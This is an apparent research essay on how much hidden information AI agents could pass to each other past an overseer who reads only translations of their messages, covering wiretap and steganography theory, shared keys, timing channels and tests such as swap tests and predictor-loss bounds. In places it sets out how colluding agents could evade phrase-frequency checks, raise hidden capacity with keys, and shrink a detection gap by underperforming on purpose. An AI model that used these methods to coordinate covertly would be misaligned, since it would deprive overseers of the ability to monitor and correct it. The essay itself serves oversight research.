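An overseer who reads only glosses may never notice hidden coordination, but information theory limits how much there could be. Under parallel translation, where the receiver gets the original message and the overseer gets the gloss, agents can hide at most H(M|G) bits in a message, the size of its untranslated residue. This limit applies to every possible code, but it assumes that the gloss reveals nothing about the hidden content, and agents may be able to get around that assumption.

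### Deriving the limit

Let S be the hidden content, meaning whatever the sender is trying to get to the receiver without the overseer learning it. The message conveys I(S;M) bits about S. Four steps connect this quantity to the residue:

1. I(S;M) = I(S;M,G). Reading the gloss alongside the message teaches the receiver nothing more about S, because the translator had only the message to work from.
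2. I(S;M,G) = I(S;G) + I(S;M|G). Together, the gloss and the message convey what the gloss conveys alone, plus what the message adds for somebody who has already read the gloss.
3. I(S;G) = 0. This is the assumption that the gloss reveals nothing about S.
4. I(S;M|G) = H(M|G) − H(M|G,S) ≤ H(M|G). A reader of the gloss still has H(M|G) bits of uncertainty about the message. The message and S can't have more information in common than that.

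The result is

I(S;M) ≤ H(M|G)

In the original warehouse, the residue is 3 bits, so the sending robot could use a signal to pick from at most eight prearranged instructions if the receiver must identify the choice correctly every time.

The limit is often higher than the amount a sender can hide, because the sender may control only part of the residue. Suppose half of the parcels lie in one particular bin and the other half could go in any of the eight bins in an aisle. The robot has 3 bits of free choice half the time and none otherwise, so it can convey an average of at most 1.5 bits per message about anything unrelated to the parcels, even though the residue is 3 bits.

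If the gloss reveals something about S, the third step fails and the limit becomes I(S;G) + H(M|G). A small average leak can also be misleading. *Wiretap Channels* (Yang, Schaefer and Poor, 2017) distinguishes secrecy on average from secrecy for the most exposed message. If the gloss fully revealed one hidden instruction in a thousand and nothing about the others, the average leak would be tiny, but the overseer would catch that one instruction whenever the agents used it.

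### Adding up a conversation

Agents usually exchange many messages, each of which depends on earlier ones. The same derivation works if M₁ to Mₙ are all the messages in the conversation, in both directions, and G₁ to Gₙ are their glosses:

I(S; M₁,…,Mₙ) ≤ H(M₁,…,Mₙ | G₁,…,Gₙ) ≤ H(M₁|G₁) + … + H(Mₙ|Gₙ)

The first inequality comes from treating the conversation as one long message. The second comes from taking the messages in order and adding up the uncertainty that remains in each one for somebody who knows the earlier messages and all the glosses. Extra knowledge can't increase uncertainty on average, so ignoring everything except a message's own gloss gives a figure at least as large.

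Adding up the separate residues therefore gives a safe upper limit, but that limit can be far too high. If a robot picks a bin at random and then names it in ten messages, the ten residues add up to 30 bits. The whole conversation has a residue of only 3 bits, because the last nine messages repeat what the receiver already knows.

The sum has to include the replies, even if only one agent has anything to hide. A reply can contain random bits that the gloss leaves out, and the other agent can use those bits as a key to disguise content in its own glosses. It may therefore send more hidden bits than its own residue could carry, but never more than both agents' residues combined. Information theorists use directed information to measure the flow in one direction separately. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces this measure to work by Marko in the 1960s and a definition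 by Massey from 1990.

The limit applies to everything the agents hide, taken together, so they may be able to exceed it if each secret only has to be protected individually. In *Previous Messages Provide the Key to Achieve Shannon Capacity* (2014), earlier secret messages serve as keys for later ones, which raises the secret rate to the full capacity of the channel. In the warehouse, that would be 6 bits per message instead of 3. If the agents have no other source of keys, the glosses must then reveal something about the secrets jointly, even if they reveal nothing about any one secret. For example, an overseer might work out that two hidden yes-or-no answers were the same without learning whether they were yes or no. The sum of the residues is therefore not a reliable limit for an overseer who is worried about individual secrets in a long conversation.

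### The wiretap channel

So far we know only that the residue is an upper limit on the number of hidden bits, and perhaps no code could reach it. Information theorists have already settled whether one can, by studying a sender whose signal goes to both an intended receiver and an eavesdropper.

Wyner analysed this arrangement in *The Wire-Tap Channel* (1975). The eavesdropper listens through a second, noisy channel, and the sender chooses a code that leaves the eavesdropper as uncertain as possible about the data. Wyner measured that uncertainty by *equivocation*, another name for conditional entropy. The sender has to trade transmission speed against equivocation, but can transmit reliably and in nearly perfect secrecy at rates up to a limit called the *secrecy capacity*. The sender and receiver don't need a shared password, because the receiver gets a better copy of the signal than the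 eavesdropper does.

In Wyner's model, the eavesdropper gets a degraded version of what the receiver gets, just as a gloss is a degraded version of the message. In 1978, Csiszár and Körner dropped that requirement and let the sender simultaneously transmit private messages for one receiver and common messages for both. Parallel translation has much the same structure, because the receiver and the overseer both get the content of the gloss, and only the receiver gets the rest.

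Hou and Kramer (2013), in *Effective Secrecy*, give the general formula for the secrecy capacity:

C = max [I(V;Y) − I(V;Z)]

Here Y is what the receiver observes, and Z is what the eavesdropper observes. V is what the sender chooses before adding any deliberate randomness. The maximum covers all the ways the sender could choose V and turn it into a signal. The secrecy capacity is therefore the largest amount by which the receiver's information about V can exceed the eavesdropper's.

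An agent that gets the original message has an exact channel, so Y is the message M, while Z is the gloss G. For exact channels, as Yang and colleagues explain, the formula simplifies to

C = max H(M|G)

where the maximum covers all the ways the sender could distribute its messages. So the limit is reachable. A sender with a free choice of messages can hide as many bits as the largest residue it can create.

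This also holds if the translator picks its words partly at random, as long as each choice is independent of the others. The sender may then need a code spread over many messages to get close to the capacity. Yang and colleagues calculated how far codes that use fewer messages fall below the capacity. The shortfall is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of messages, so a hundred times as many messages reduce it to about a tenth. If the translator follows a fixed rule, as in the warehouse, one message can be enough.

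For vectors of numbers, Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman showed a comparable result in *The Gaussian Wire-Tap Channel*. With Gaussian noise, the secrecy capacity is the receiver's capacity minus the eavesdropper's. For the idealized vector considered earlier, with an FVE of 0.7 and a noise variance of 0.01, the receiver's capacity is about 13,640 bits and the overseer's is about 3,560, if the gloss counts as a noisy copy of the vector. The difference agrees with the earlier estimate of about 10,100 hidden bits.

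### Only the largest group matters

With an exact channel and a fixed gloss rule, working out the secrecy capacity takes nothing more than counting. If a phrase covers n messages, a reader of that phrase has at most log₂ n bits of uncertainty about which one the sender used. The residue is an average over phrases, so it can't exceed the figure for the phrase that covers the most messages. The sender can reach that figure by using only messages from the largest group, all equally often. The overseer then reads the same phrase every time and learns nothing about the hidden content. Therefore

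C = log₂ (number of messages in the largest group that shares a gloss)

The secrecy capacity can be a good deal higher than the ordinary residue. The earlier translator named seven bins exactly and described the other 57 as "a bin in the main hall". Its residue was 5.2 bits when all the signals were equally likely, but its secrecy capacity is log₂ 57, about 5.8 bits. The seven exact translations don't lower the capacity, because a sender with something to hide can avoid those signals.

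A less extreme case shows what an overseer gains from additional checks. Suppose there are 64 messages and eight phrases, which cover 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 16 and 16 messages. If the sender can use the phrases however it likes, the limit is log₂ 16 = 4 bits per message. Splitting one of the groups of 16 wouldn't lower the limit, because two others would remain. With only eight phrases, the lowest limit a translator could achieve is 3 bits, by having each phrase cover eight messages.

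A sender that hides 4 bits in every message can use only the three broadest phrases. If all 64 messages are equally likely in ordinary use, those phrases make up 75% of an ordinary log. The chance that 20 ordinary messages in a row would all use those three phrases is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so an overseer who just counts phrases would soon notice.

To pass that check, the sender has to keep using each phrase as often as usual. Each phrase then contributes in proportion to the number of messages it covers:

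(1×0 + 1×0 + 2×1 + 4×2 + 8×3 + 16×4 + 16×4 + 16×4) / 64 = 226/64 ≈ 3.53 bits

The check has cost the sender about half a bit per message.

A developer could also store the original messages and count how often each one occurs, without understanding them. The counts make no difference if all the messages under a phrase are equally common. But suppose that in each group of 16, one message is normally used half the time and the other 15 share the rest equally. Someone reading the phrase then has about 2.95 bits of uncertainty about which message was sent, instead of 4. A sender that has to reproduce this pattern can hide at most 2.75 bits per message on average.

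| What the sender has to keep normal | Limit per message |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 bits |
| How often each phrase appears | 3.53 bits |
| How often each phrase and each original message appears | 2.75 bits |

Checking which messages tend to follow which would lower the limit further if ordinary messages are partly predictable from earlier ones.

### Hiding the content and hiding that there is any

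An overseer who notices that five phrases have disappeared from the log knows that something is going on, but can't read the missing phrases. Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) draws a related distinction between "concealment systems", such as invisible ink, which hide the existence of a message from the enemy, and other ways of keeping a message secret.

Hou and Kramer combine the two goals in one formula. Let P_G be how often each gloss appears when the agents are hiding something, and Q_G how often the overseer expects to see it when they aren't. With P_SG for the joint probabilities of hidden content and gloss, and P_S for those of the hidden content alone:

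D_KL(P_SG ‖ P_S Q_G) = I(S;G) + D_KL(P_G ‖ Q_G)

The quantity I(S;G) measures how much the gloss reveals about the content, and D_KL(P_G ‖ Q_G) measures how unusual the glosses look. Either can be zero without the other. Robots that use only the broadest phrases hide their content but make the log look unusual. If they instead used each phrase at its usual frequency but let the hidden content influence which one they chose, the log would look normal, but an overseer who knew the code could read some of the content.

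Looking normal does hide the content if each possible hidden instruction, taken separately, produces glosses with the ordinary frequencies. The frequencies are then the same for all instructions, so the overseer can't tell the instructions apart. *Identification Under the Semantic Effective Secrecy Constraint* (2025) adopts this stricter standard.

Hou and Kramer also proved that requiring both kinds of hiding doesn't lower the secrecy capacity when the code's designers can choose the pattern of traffic that counts as ordinary. An agent with a job to do normally can't choose that pattern, because its work determines how often each phrase appears. The drop from 4 bits to 3.53 is therefore consistent with their theorem.

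### When nobody can detect a hidden message

A stricter test is whether someone with the original messages could detect that they contain anything hidden. Cachin proposed a definition of this kind of undetectability in 1998, building on a puzzle by Gustavus Simmons in which two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. The plan fails if the warden sees any sign of a hidden message. Hiding messages so that their presence goes unnoticed is called *steganography*.

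As Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, sets it out, the warden has to decide whether a message came from the ordinary distribution P_C or from the distribution P_S that results when the sender hides something. (The S here stands for "stegotext", a message with hidden content.) The hiding is ε-secure if

D_KL(P_C ‖ P_S) ≤ ε

and perfectly secure if ε is zero. With perfect security, the two distributions are identical, and the warden can do no better than guess.

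The number ε also limits how well a warden can detect an imperfect hiding method. If the warden never accuses an innocent sender, the chance of missing a hidden message is at least 2^(−ε), or about 93% at ε = 0.1 bits. Over 100 independent messages with the same ε, the minimum chance of missing the hidden communication in the whole record falls to 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. For long records, the best statistical tests improve at roughly this exponential rate. A code that has to survive a long audit therefore needs to stay much closer to ordinary behaviour than a code for one message.

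Cachin gives an example that closely resembles messages with the same gloss. A sender may send a picture, and has a set of pictures that look identical. If it picks one at random when it has nothing to hide, it can at other times let hidden content determine the choice without changing the distribution, provided the content also looks random, which encryption can ensure. With 16 pictures, the choice can carry up to 4 bits. But if innocent senders always use the same picture, sending any other is suspicious, so the sender can't hide content without risking detection.

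An undetectable message can't carry more hidden content than the entropy of ordinary messages, H(M). Under perfect security, messages with hidden content have the same distribution as ordinary ones, so they have the same entropy, and the receiver can't learn more from a message than its entropy. If the agents share no secret and the gloss must reveal nothing, the limit is the ordinary H(M|G), which is why the 2.75 bits in the warehouse example is the lowest of the three limits.

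Agents with rigid habits of expression therefore have little room to hide anything. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) applies the same reasoning to colluding agents, which can become harder to detect by behaving more like innocent ones, but only if they pass less hidden information.

Cachin points out a weakness in his own definition. Encrypted text looks like random bits, so it counts as perfectly secure whenever ordinary messages are also random bits, but no warden would let prisoners send each other random bits. The definition depends on what the overseer accepts as ordinary, and developers who let agents exchange long vectors with unexplained variation have accepted something similar to random bits. The definition also assumes that the overseer knows the distribution of ordinary messages. The overseer would have to estimate it from old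 records, and if the agents were already hiding content when those records were made, the hidden content would count as normal.

Perfect security is unattainable for messages written by people, because the sender would need an exact model of how a person writes. Language models, however, generate words from probabilities that software can calculate. Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* reports that a team including Samuel Sokota and Christian Schroeder de Witt proved that hidden messages in machine-generated media can meet Cachin's standard. Schroeder de Witt estimated that 30 seconds of generated voicemail could conceal about 225 kilobytes, or 1.8 million bits. Jessica Fridrich, who studies how to detect hidden data, told the magazine that "everything depends on what will be typical".

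Methods for hiding information in text can come close to the limit, storing almost as many bits as the entropy of the response, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the theft of AI models through their own responses. Watermarks, which label a text as machine-written, hold far less. Even the highest-capacity schemes embed about 1 bit in text with roughly 128 bits of entropy, mainly because they have to survive editing.

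### Entropy depends on what the overseer knows

Rinberg and colleagues show in their main result how an overseer with more information can lower the limit. The software that picks a language model's words generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so somebody with a trusted copy of the model, the same input and the same seed can predict nearly every word. The little uncertainty that remains comes mostly from tiny differences in how computers round numbers. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, checking responses in this way cut the information a thief could hide by more than 99.5%. A theft that would have taken about a day would take more than 200 days.

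This check would be less useful against agents that coordinate by themselves, because it detects a tampered program that changes the model's choice of words. If the model itself produces a message with hidden content, the trusted copy will produce the same message from the same input, so the check won't detect the hidden content. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method, which doesn't protect against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour.

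Known seeds would still help, because a sender whose words are fully determined by its input and a known seed can't choose at random among equally good phrasings. It could still pass on something about its input, so an overseer who doesn't know the input would remain uncertain. Cachin allows for background knowledge by letting the distribution of ordinary messages depend on facts known to everyone, such as the weather or a news report. For agents, the relevant entropy is what remains given everything the overseer knows about the agent's task and situation.

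### What the limit doesn't cover

The residue limit doesn't count hidden content in the gloss itself. Two agents could treat an ordinary English phrase as having an extra meaning, which would reach the receiver even if it got only the translation. In principle the hidden content could then be recovered from the gloss, so I(S;G) is above zero, but an overseer who doesn't know about the extra meaning would learn nothing about that content. Warehouse robots that can choose both the aisle and the bin within it could pass each other up to 6 hidden bits per message, twice the residue limit.

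A shared secret key makes this possible even against an overseer who knows the entire code. A key is random information that both agents have and the overseer lacks. Schaefer, Khisti and Poor (2017), in *Secure Broadcasting Using Independent Secret Keys*, review the formula for a wiretap channel with a key. For an exact channel and K bits of fresh key per message, it becomes

C = max min { H(M|G) + K, H(M) }

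Each bit of key adds one bit to the secrecy capacity until the agents are using the entire message. In the warehouse, 1 bit of key per message raises the capacity from 3 bits to 4, and 3 bits raise it to the maximum of 6. At that point, the gloss would look random to the overseer, and the quality of the translation would no longer affect how much the agents could hide. Two agents could share a key if, for instance, a developer gave them both the same private random data or one sent it to the other in an earlier message. The conversation limit already counts key bits that the agents exchange through the residue, but not a key they had before the conversation began.

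*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* points out that agents can also communicate through the timing of their messages and through their use of tools, and that a capable model can change its behaviour as it goes along. If an agent could choose among four delays that its partner can tell apart, each message could carry 2 more bits, whatever the translator did.

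The derivation still works if M stands for everything the receiver observes and G for everything the overseer observes. If the log records each delay as precisely as the receiver can measure it, the delays are part of the gloss, so the overseer can check them for unusual patterns. If the log rounds them to the nearest minute, the finer differences are part of the residue.

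## Can that capacity be measured for working agents?

The overseer in the warehouse example knows every signal, phrase and probability, but an overseer of working agents has only logs and, with luck, copies of the agents to experiment on. To conclude that the agents are safe, the overseer needs an upper bound on the hidden information. Most measurements give only a lower bound. If an investigator finds that a robot's signals reveal its battery level, the signals contain at least 1 hidden bit and may contain more. If the investigator finds nothing, the lower bound is zero, which is true of every channel and so doesn't show that this one is safe.

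### Counting messages

For a small code, a developer can find an upper bound on what the agents can hide by listing every possible message, running the translator on each one and grouping the messages that get the same gloss. The size of the largest group sets the secrecy capacity. The developer doesn't need to know what the signals mean or what the agents want, but the list must be complete and the translator must follow a fixed rule.

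Shannon's capacity is an average over many uses of a channel, but one message may be enough to do damage. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019), a paper on leaks from computer systems, therefore also considers how much a single output raises the chance of guessing a secret. If the receiver can tell eight messages apart, one message can multiply its chance of guessing right by at most eight, for example from 1 in 80 to 1 in 10. A result nicknamed the "miracle" theorem extends this limit to any goal the receiver might have.

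Counting only observed messages gives a lower bound on capacity. *NIFuzz* (2025) describes a tool that runs a program repeatedly and counts the different public outputs that its secrets can produce. A thousand different outputs would prove a leak of at least log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits per run. Each output takes at least one run to find, so proving a leak of 40 bits would take about a trillion runs. The Heartbleed bug in the encryption software OpenSSL could leak 64 kilobytes at a time, or about 524,000 bits, which is far more than this method could ever prove.

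Sampling can also give an upper bound if the code is small. Suppose a developer wants to know how much the 64 warehouse signals reveal about whether a robot's battery is more than half full. There are K = 128 combinations of signal and battery state. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives the number of samples needed for the observed frequencies to differ from the true ones by at most ε in total, with an error risk of α:

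n = (2/ε²) × ln[(2^K − 2)/α]

For ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, this is about 18,300 messages. Estimating the information to within a small fraction of a bit requires a smaller ε and therefore many more messages. The number also grows roughly in proportion to K. The naming game of Sendra-Arranz and colleagues allows 91,125 three-syllable words, so it would take about 25 million messages to reach the same precision. Even then, the estimate would cover only what the code reveals about the battery.

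For long messages, counting the possible messages gives a limit too high to be useful. The messages in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* are vectors made up of 4 × 128 numbers of 16 bits each, so a message can contain at most 8,192 bits. In one task, the first agent knew which of ten slots it needed a code for, and the second agent had the table of codes. The first agent gave the right code 9.8% of the time without messages and 100% of the time with them. This roughly tenfold increase means the messages conveyed at least about 3.3 bits. The experiment doesn't show where between 3.3 and 8,192 bits the capacity lies. A gloss would lower the upper figure, but nobody could measure by how much, because that would require running a translator on 2^8,192 possible messages.

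Text has the same problem. The limit of about 1,500 bits for 100 tokens counts every possible sequence, but nearly all of those sequences are gibberish that no agent would send. A count of possible vectors likewise includes ones that differ too slightly for any receiver to tell apart.

### What samples can prove

Training a decoder to look for hidden content is an alternative to counting. Denamganaï's probe, for example, detected from a model's activations whether a hint had changed the answer. A decoder looks only for the fact it was trained to find and may fail to extract even that, so its failure is weak evidence that nothing is hidden. For this reason, Zhang and Emu treat their estimates of what a message encodes about its sender as lower bounds. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, reports that normalizing agents'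 messages left no capacity for nearly all of the fifteen hiding methods tested, but an untested method might still work.

A more ambitious approach is to estimate all the information that two things share, without naming any particular fact. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on every method of this kind. Suppose a method examines N independent samples and reports a lower bound on the mutual information. Suppose also that its answer is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the true probabilities are. Then, for N of at least 50, there is at least a 96% chance that the answer will be no higher than

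2 ln N + 5

in natural-logarithm units. With a million samples, this comes to about 47 bits, even if the true figure is 10,000. Proving that two things share 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

This is because a sample shows the size of a large collection mainly through repeats. If somebody draws a million lottery tickets and no number comes up twice, there are probably at least hundreds of billions of different tickets. But they can't tell from the draw whether there are a trillion tickets or a trillion trillion. A trillion possibilities correspond to about 40 bits, most of the 47.

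McAllester and Stratos prove this by constructing, for any distribution with very many possible values, a second one with only a modest multiple of N² values. Samples from the two show nearly the same pattern of repeats. A method that is reliable for every distribution must give a low answer for the smaller one, so it must also give a low answer for the larger one.

They also prove a stricter limit of ln N, about 20 bits for a million samples, for lower bounds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which several popular estimators use to estimate mutual information. Both limits apply to methods that assume nothing about the probabilities, so a researcher who knows more about how the agents produce their messages may be able to prove a higher bound.

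These theorems make it hard to prove that a channel is large, but not to prove that it is small. In practice, if a study of a million messages shows only that a channel carries "at least 30 bits", the true figure could still be a hundred times higher.

### An upper bound from prediction

Upper bounds on entropy are easier to obtain, as McAllester and Stratos also show. Applied to glosses, their argument suggests training a model to predict the original message from its translation. If the model gives message m the probability q(m|g) after reading gloss g, then

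H(M|G) ≤ E[−log₂ q(M|G)]

because no predictor can do better on average than the true probabilities. The right-hand side is the model's average loss, which a developer can measure on messages that the model didn't train on. The untranslated residue can't be larger than this, and neither can the hidden content, as long as the gloss reveals nothing about it.

The sampling error is manageable. If the loss on any one message is at most F bits, then with probability 1 − δ the average over N independent messages is within

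F × √[ln(2/δ) / 2N]

of its true value. For messages of 100 tokens, F could be about 1,500 bits. At 95% confidence, 10,000 messages would then fix the average to within about 20 bits, and a million messages to within about 2. As an invented example, a predictor that needed 1 bit per token would give an upper bound of about 100 bits per message, compared with 1,500 from counting.

That might still be far above the amount of hidden content. A poor predictor overstates the residue, and even a perfect predictor's loss includes harmless variation, such as the choice between "big" and "large". Even a perfect predictor also can't distinguish encrypted instructions from random noise, since neither is predictable. McAllester and Stratos note that nobody can rule out future models that predict much better than current ones, so a high loss doesn't prove that the residue is large.

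The bound applies only to traffic like the sample, while the secrecy capacity is defined for a sender that can choose its messages freely. But a developer could keep measuring the loss as new messages arrive. If the agents started hiding content in the residue, the new average loss would still limit how much they could hide, and a rise in that loss would be a warning.

McAllester and Stratos tested the method on English and German sentences that were translations of each other, not on agents. They measured how much better a model predicted a sentence when it could see the translation, and estimated that the two sentences shared 54.7 bits of information. For randomly paired sentences, the estimate was −2.6 bits, which is impossible but close to the correct answer of zero. These estimates aren't bounds in either direction, because each is the difference between two upper bounds. To get an upper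 bound on the residue, a developer needs only the model's loss when it can see the translation.

### Information that a reader can use

A message can contain far more information than its receiver is able to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, deal with this by specifying the reader first. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reader can apply, and Y the thing it wants to know. The reader's remaining uncertainty after seeing message M is the lowest average loss that any of those rules achieves:

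H_V(Y|M) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y|M)]

Usable information is the reduction in that uncertainty:

I_V(M → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|M)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without the message. If V includes every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages contain a lot of Shannon information about the opponent's plans, but a reader who can't break the encryption can use almost none of it. Decrypting them increases the usable information, even though no computation can add Shannon information, by the data-processing inequality. For the same reason, a gloss can be far more useful to a human overseer than the vector it came from.

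Usable information is also easier to estimate. If the set of rules is simple enough, the error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, even for long vectors. But the estimate applies only to the readers in V. An overseer who tests vectors with weighted sums learns how much a weighted sum can extract, and a language model that receives the same vectors may extract more. Xu and colleagues show that, for readers restricted to linear predictions with errors of a fixed size, usable information reduces to an unnormalized version of the fraction of variance explained, the usual score for rebuilt vectors.

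To measure what a message adds to its translation, a researcher can treat the gloss as something the reader already has. *Conditional probing* (2021) supplies the formula, with any baseline in the place of the gloss G:

I_V(M → Y | G) = H_V(Y|G) − H_V(Y|G,M)

The researcher trains two probes to predict Y. The first gets the gloss and a row of zeros in place of the message, and the second gets the gloss and the message. Any improvement in the second probe's predictions comes from information that the reader could not get from the gloss alone. In Denamganaï's experiment, Y would be whether the hint had changed the answer, and the result would be at most 1 bit. As with the belief scores for learned codes, the researcher has to think of Y beforehand.

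### Comparing an informed reader with an uninformed one

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, measure hidden content by its effect on decisions. Their method compares the receiver with a trusted model that stands in for the overseer. The trusted model should have similar abilities but no knowledge of any private code. Both attempt the same task with and without the message, and each one's gain is the improvement in its best achievable score:

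gain = score with the message − score without it

The *steganographic gap* is the receiver's gain minus the trusted model's gain. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives a normalized version:

normalized gap = 1 − (trusted model's gain / receiver's gain)

A value of 0 means that the two benefit equally, and a value of 1 means that only the receiver benefits.

In one experiment, models tracked a coin through a series of flips. The researchers had trained some of them to write their reasoning in a private code. Each model then read its own reasoning, so it was both sender and receiver. For the model with the more elaborate code, the reasoning raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. A reader trained on the same task without any code gained only about 4 points from the same text, a normalized gap of 0.92. A reader that knew part of the code gained 37 points, a gap of 0.29, and a copy of the model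 itself had a gap close to zero. The measure therefore gave the expected results when the researchers knew the right answer. They didn't test it on messages between separate agents, though they say the extension is straightforward.

Anwar and colleagues state three assumptions:

- The overseer can intercept the message and replay it to both readers.
- The overseer can observe how each reader would respond without letting it do anything harmful or irreversible.
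- The hidden content affects behaviour during the test. If the receiver waits until later to act on it, the gap can be zero.

The test also needs a task that the message's content is relevant to. A message about which invoice to pay may produce no gap on a test about delivery dates. A receiver that recognizes the test could shrink the gap by deliberately doing badly. Differences in ability can also distort the result. When Anwar and colleagues gave a weaker trusted model mostly readable text, it sometimes gained more than the receiver did, because it had more room to improve. A positive gap can also arise because the trusted model is less capable than the receiver, even if nothing was hidden on purpose.

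To apply this to translation, an overseer could give the receiver the original message and the trusted model only the gloss. The gap in accuracy between them would show how much the missing content helped with the chosen task. It doesn't convert neatly into capacity, because one hidden bit that decides the outcome can produce a large gap, while thousands of irrelevant bits produce none. The gap may be more useful than capacity when the overseer has a particular danger in mind, but it doesn't put an upper limit on what the agents could do with the rest of the message.

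### The swap test

The swap test is the most direct way to find out whether a receiver uses the untranslated residue. It has five steps:

1. Record a message, its gloss and everything else the receiver had at that moment, including its memory of earlier exchanges.
2. Find another real message from the same sender with the same gloss.
3. Restore the receiver to the moment before the message arrived. Deliver the original in some runs and the substitute in others, and keep everything else the same.
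4. As a control, replace some messages with identical copies. Any difference that appears must come from chance or from a fault in the set-up.
5. Compare the receiver's choices within each situation, and only then combine the situations.

Real messages make better substitutes than blank or random ones. Lowe and colleagues warn that a neural network may fail on an unfamiliar input, such as a message of zeros, even if the original messages contained nothing useful. The receiver must also be the real one, with its memory intact. Dineen and colleagues found that substituted messages redirected a receiver that remembered earlier exchanges, while a receiver without that history did little better than chance even with the original messages.

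Finding two messages with the same gloss is easy in the warehouse but hard when each gloss runs to hundreds of words. A tester would probably have to accept near matches, and a change in behaviour could then come from the small difference between the glosses. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder can also write two different glosses for the same vector, which complicates the test further.

A change in the receiver's behaviour doesn't mean the agents are hiding anything. The second warehouse robot would stop at a different bin after a swap because it follows the signal, and the investigator would still have to work out whether the difference served the assigned task.

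A negative result is harder to interpret, because small effects take a great many runs to detect. Suppose the receiver chooses the first of two options 50% of the time with the original messages and 51% of the time with the substitutes. The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting an effect that isn't there (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting one that is (80% power). The number of independent runs in each arm, meaning with each kind of message, is then

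n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.51, this gives 7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 39,000.

| Share choosing the first option | Runs needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | about 380 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,600 |
| 50% and 51% | about 39,000 |
| 50% and 50.1% | about 3.9 million |

For comparison, Zhang and Emu had between 40 and 300 runs for each combination of model and benchmark. They matched their comparisons problem by problem, which makes better use of the data than comparing two independent groups. They also set a margin of one percentage point in either direction for treating an effect as negligible. None of the confidence intervals they plotted for message content fitted inside that margin, so they couldn't rule out an effect large enough to matter.

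A shift of one point could still matter, because an average of 51% could come from a receiver that ignores the residue in 49 situations out of 50 and follows it completely in the other. It could also come from a receiver that leans slightly toward one option every time, which would be getting almost no information. If a receiver followed the residue in only one situation out of 1,000, the average would be 50.05%, and detecting that would take nearly 16 million runs in each arm.

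When a signal's meaning depends on the situation, averaging across situations can hide its effect completely. Lowe and colleagues describe a game in which the first agent always announces its next action truthfully and the second always gives the best reply. The rewards change at random every round, so the best reply to the same announcement is sometimes one action and sometimes the other. Averaged over many rounds, the announcements seem to have no effect on the second agent, although it relies on them every time. The swap test therefore has to compare choices within each situation before averaging.

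Using copies of the agents can make the test more efficient. If the software always makes the same choice from the same input, one run with each message is enough to show whether swapping them changes the choice in a given situation. If 3,000 randomly chosen situations show no change, the overseer can be 95% confident that such swaps matter in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 situations of that kind. This puts an upper bound on how often the receiver responds, but not on the number of bits. It also doesn't cover a signal that takes effect only in circumstances the tests never included.

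### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured the parts of agents' messages that translation leaves out as a covert channel. The experiments that swapped vectors between agents had no glosses. Denamganaï's study had both vectors and glosses, but no second agent that might act on what the glosses left out. Anwar and colleagues compared an informed reader with an uninformed one, but the informed reader was always the model that had written the text, not a second agent.

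A learned code would be the easiest place to start. In the picture games of Levy and colleagues, a message consists of six symbols from a set of 64, so it can carry at most 36 bits. In the game that produced the best translations, the messages agents sent had an entropy of only about 7.7 bits, and the residue in ordinary play can't be larger than that. A researcher could use the recorded messages and their English captions to identify which messages share a caption and how common each message is, then swap messages that share a caption and see whether the Receiver picks a different photograph. Each trial is one choice among ten pictures, so even 39,000 runs in each arm would be feasible.

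For language models that exchange vectors, the predictor's loss is probably the most practical upper bound on that capacity. Measuring it would require training a model to assign probabilities to whole vectors, either at the precision at which they are stored or at the finest precision the receiver can distinguish. The bound could easily reach thousands of bits per message even if the agents were hiding nothing, and much of it might be rounding noise.

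## Does delivering only the translation remove the hidden channel?

A developer who can't measure the untranslated residue can still keep it from the receiving agent by using forwarded translation, which delivers only the gloss. This blocks all of the residue, however large it is and whatever code the agents use, but it doesn't stop agents from hiding content in the gloss itself.

### Why the residue can't get through

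Let S again be the content that the sender wants to hide, M the original message and G the gloss. Information about S has to take three steps to reach the receiver:

hidden content S → original message M → gloss G → receiver

The sender chooses a message, the translator writes a gloss of it, and the gloss goes to the receiver. The translator knows nothing about S except what the message reveals, so the gloss can't reveal more than the message did. This is the data-processing inequality:

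I(S;G) ≤ I(S;M)

The derivation of the residue limit also gives the size of the difference:

I(S;M) = I(S;G) + I(S;M|G)

The last quantity is the information that a receiver with only the gloss doesn't get, and it can be as large as the residue. A cleverer receiver would do no better, because processing the gloss can't recover information that the gloss doesn't contain.

Under parallel translation, the warehouse robots could hide up to 6 bits in a message if they shared a key. If the receiver gets only one of the eight aisle phrases, the limit falls to 3 bits, and those bits are in words that the overseer also reads. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a program that lets an agent send only messages from a fixed set. Even an agent acting on an attacker's instructions can then leak at most log₂(N) bits per message, where N is the number of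 permitted messages.

All this assumes that there is only one route to the receiver. If the receiver also observes something else, Y, it learns

I(S;G,Y) = I(S;G) + I(S;Y|G)

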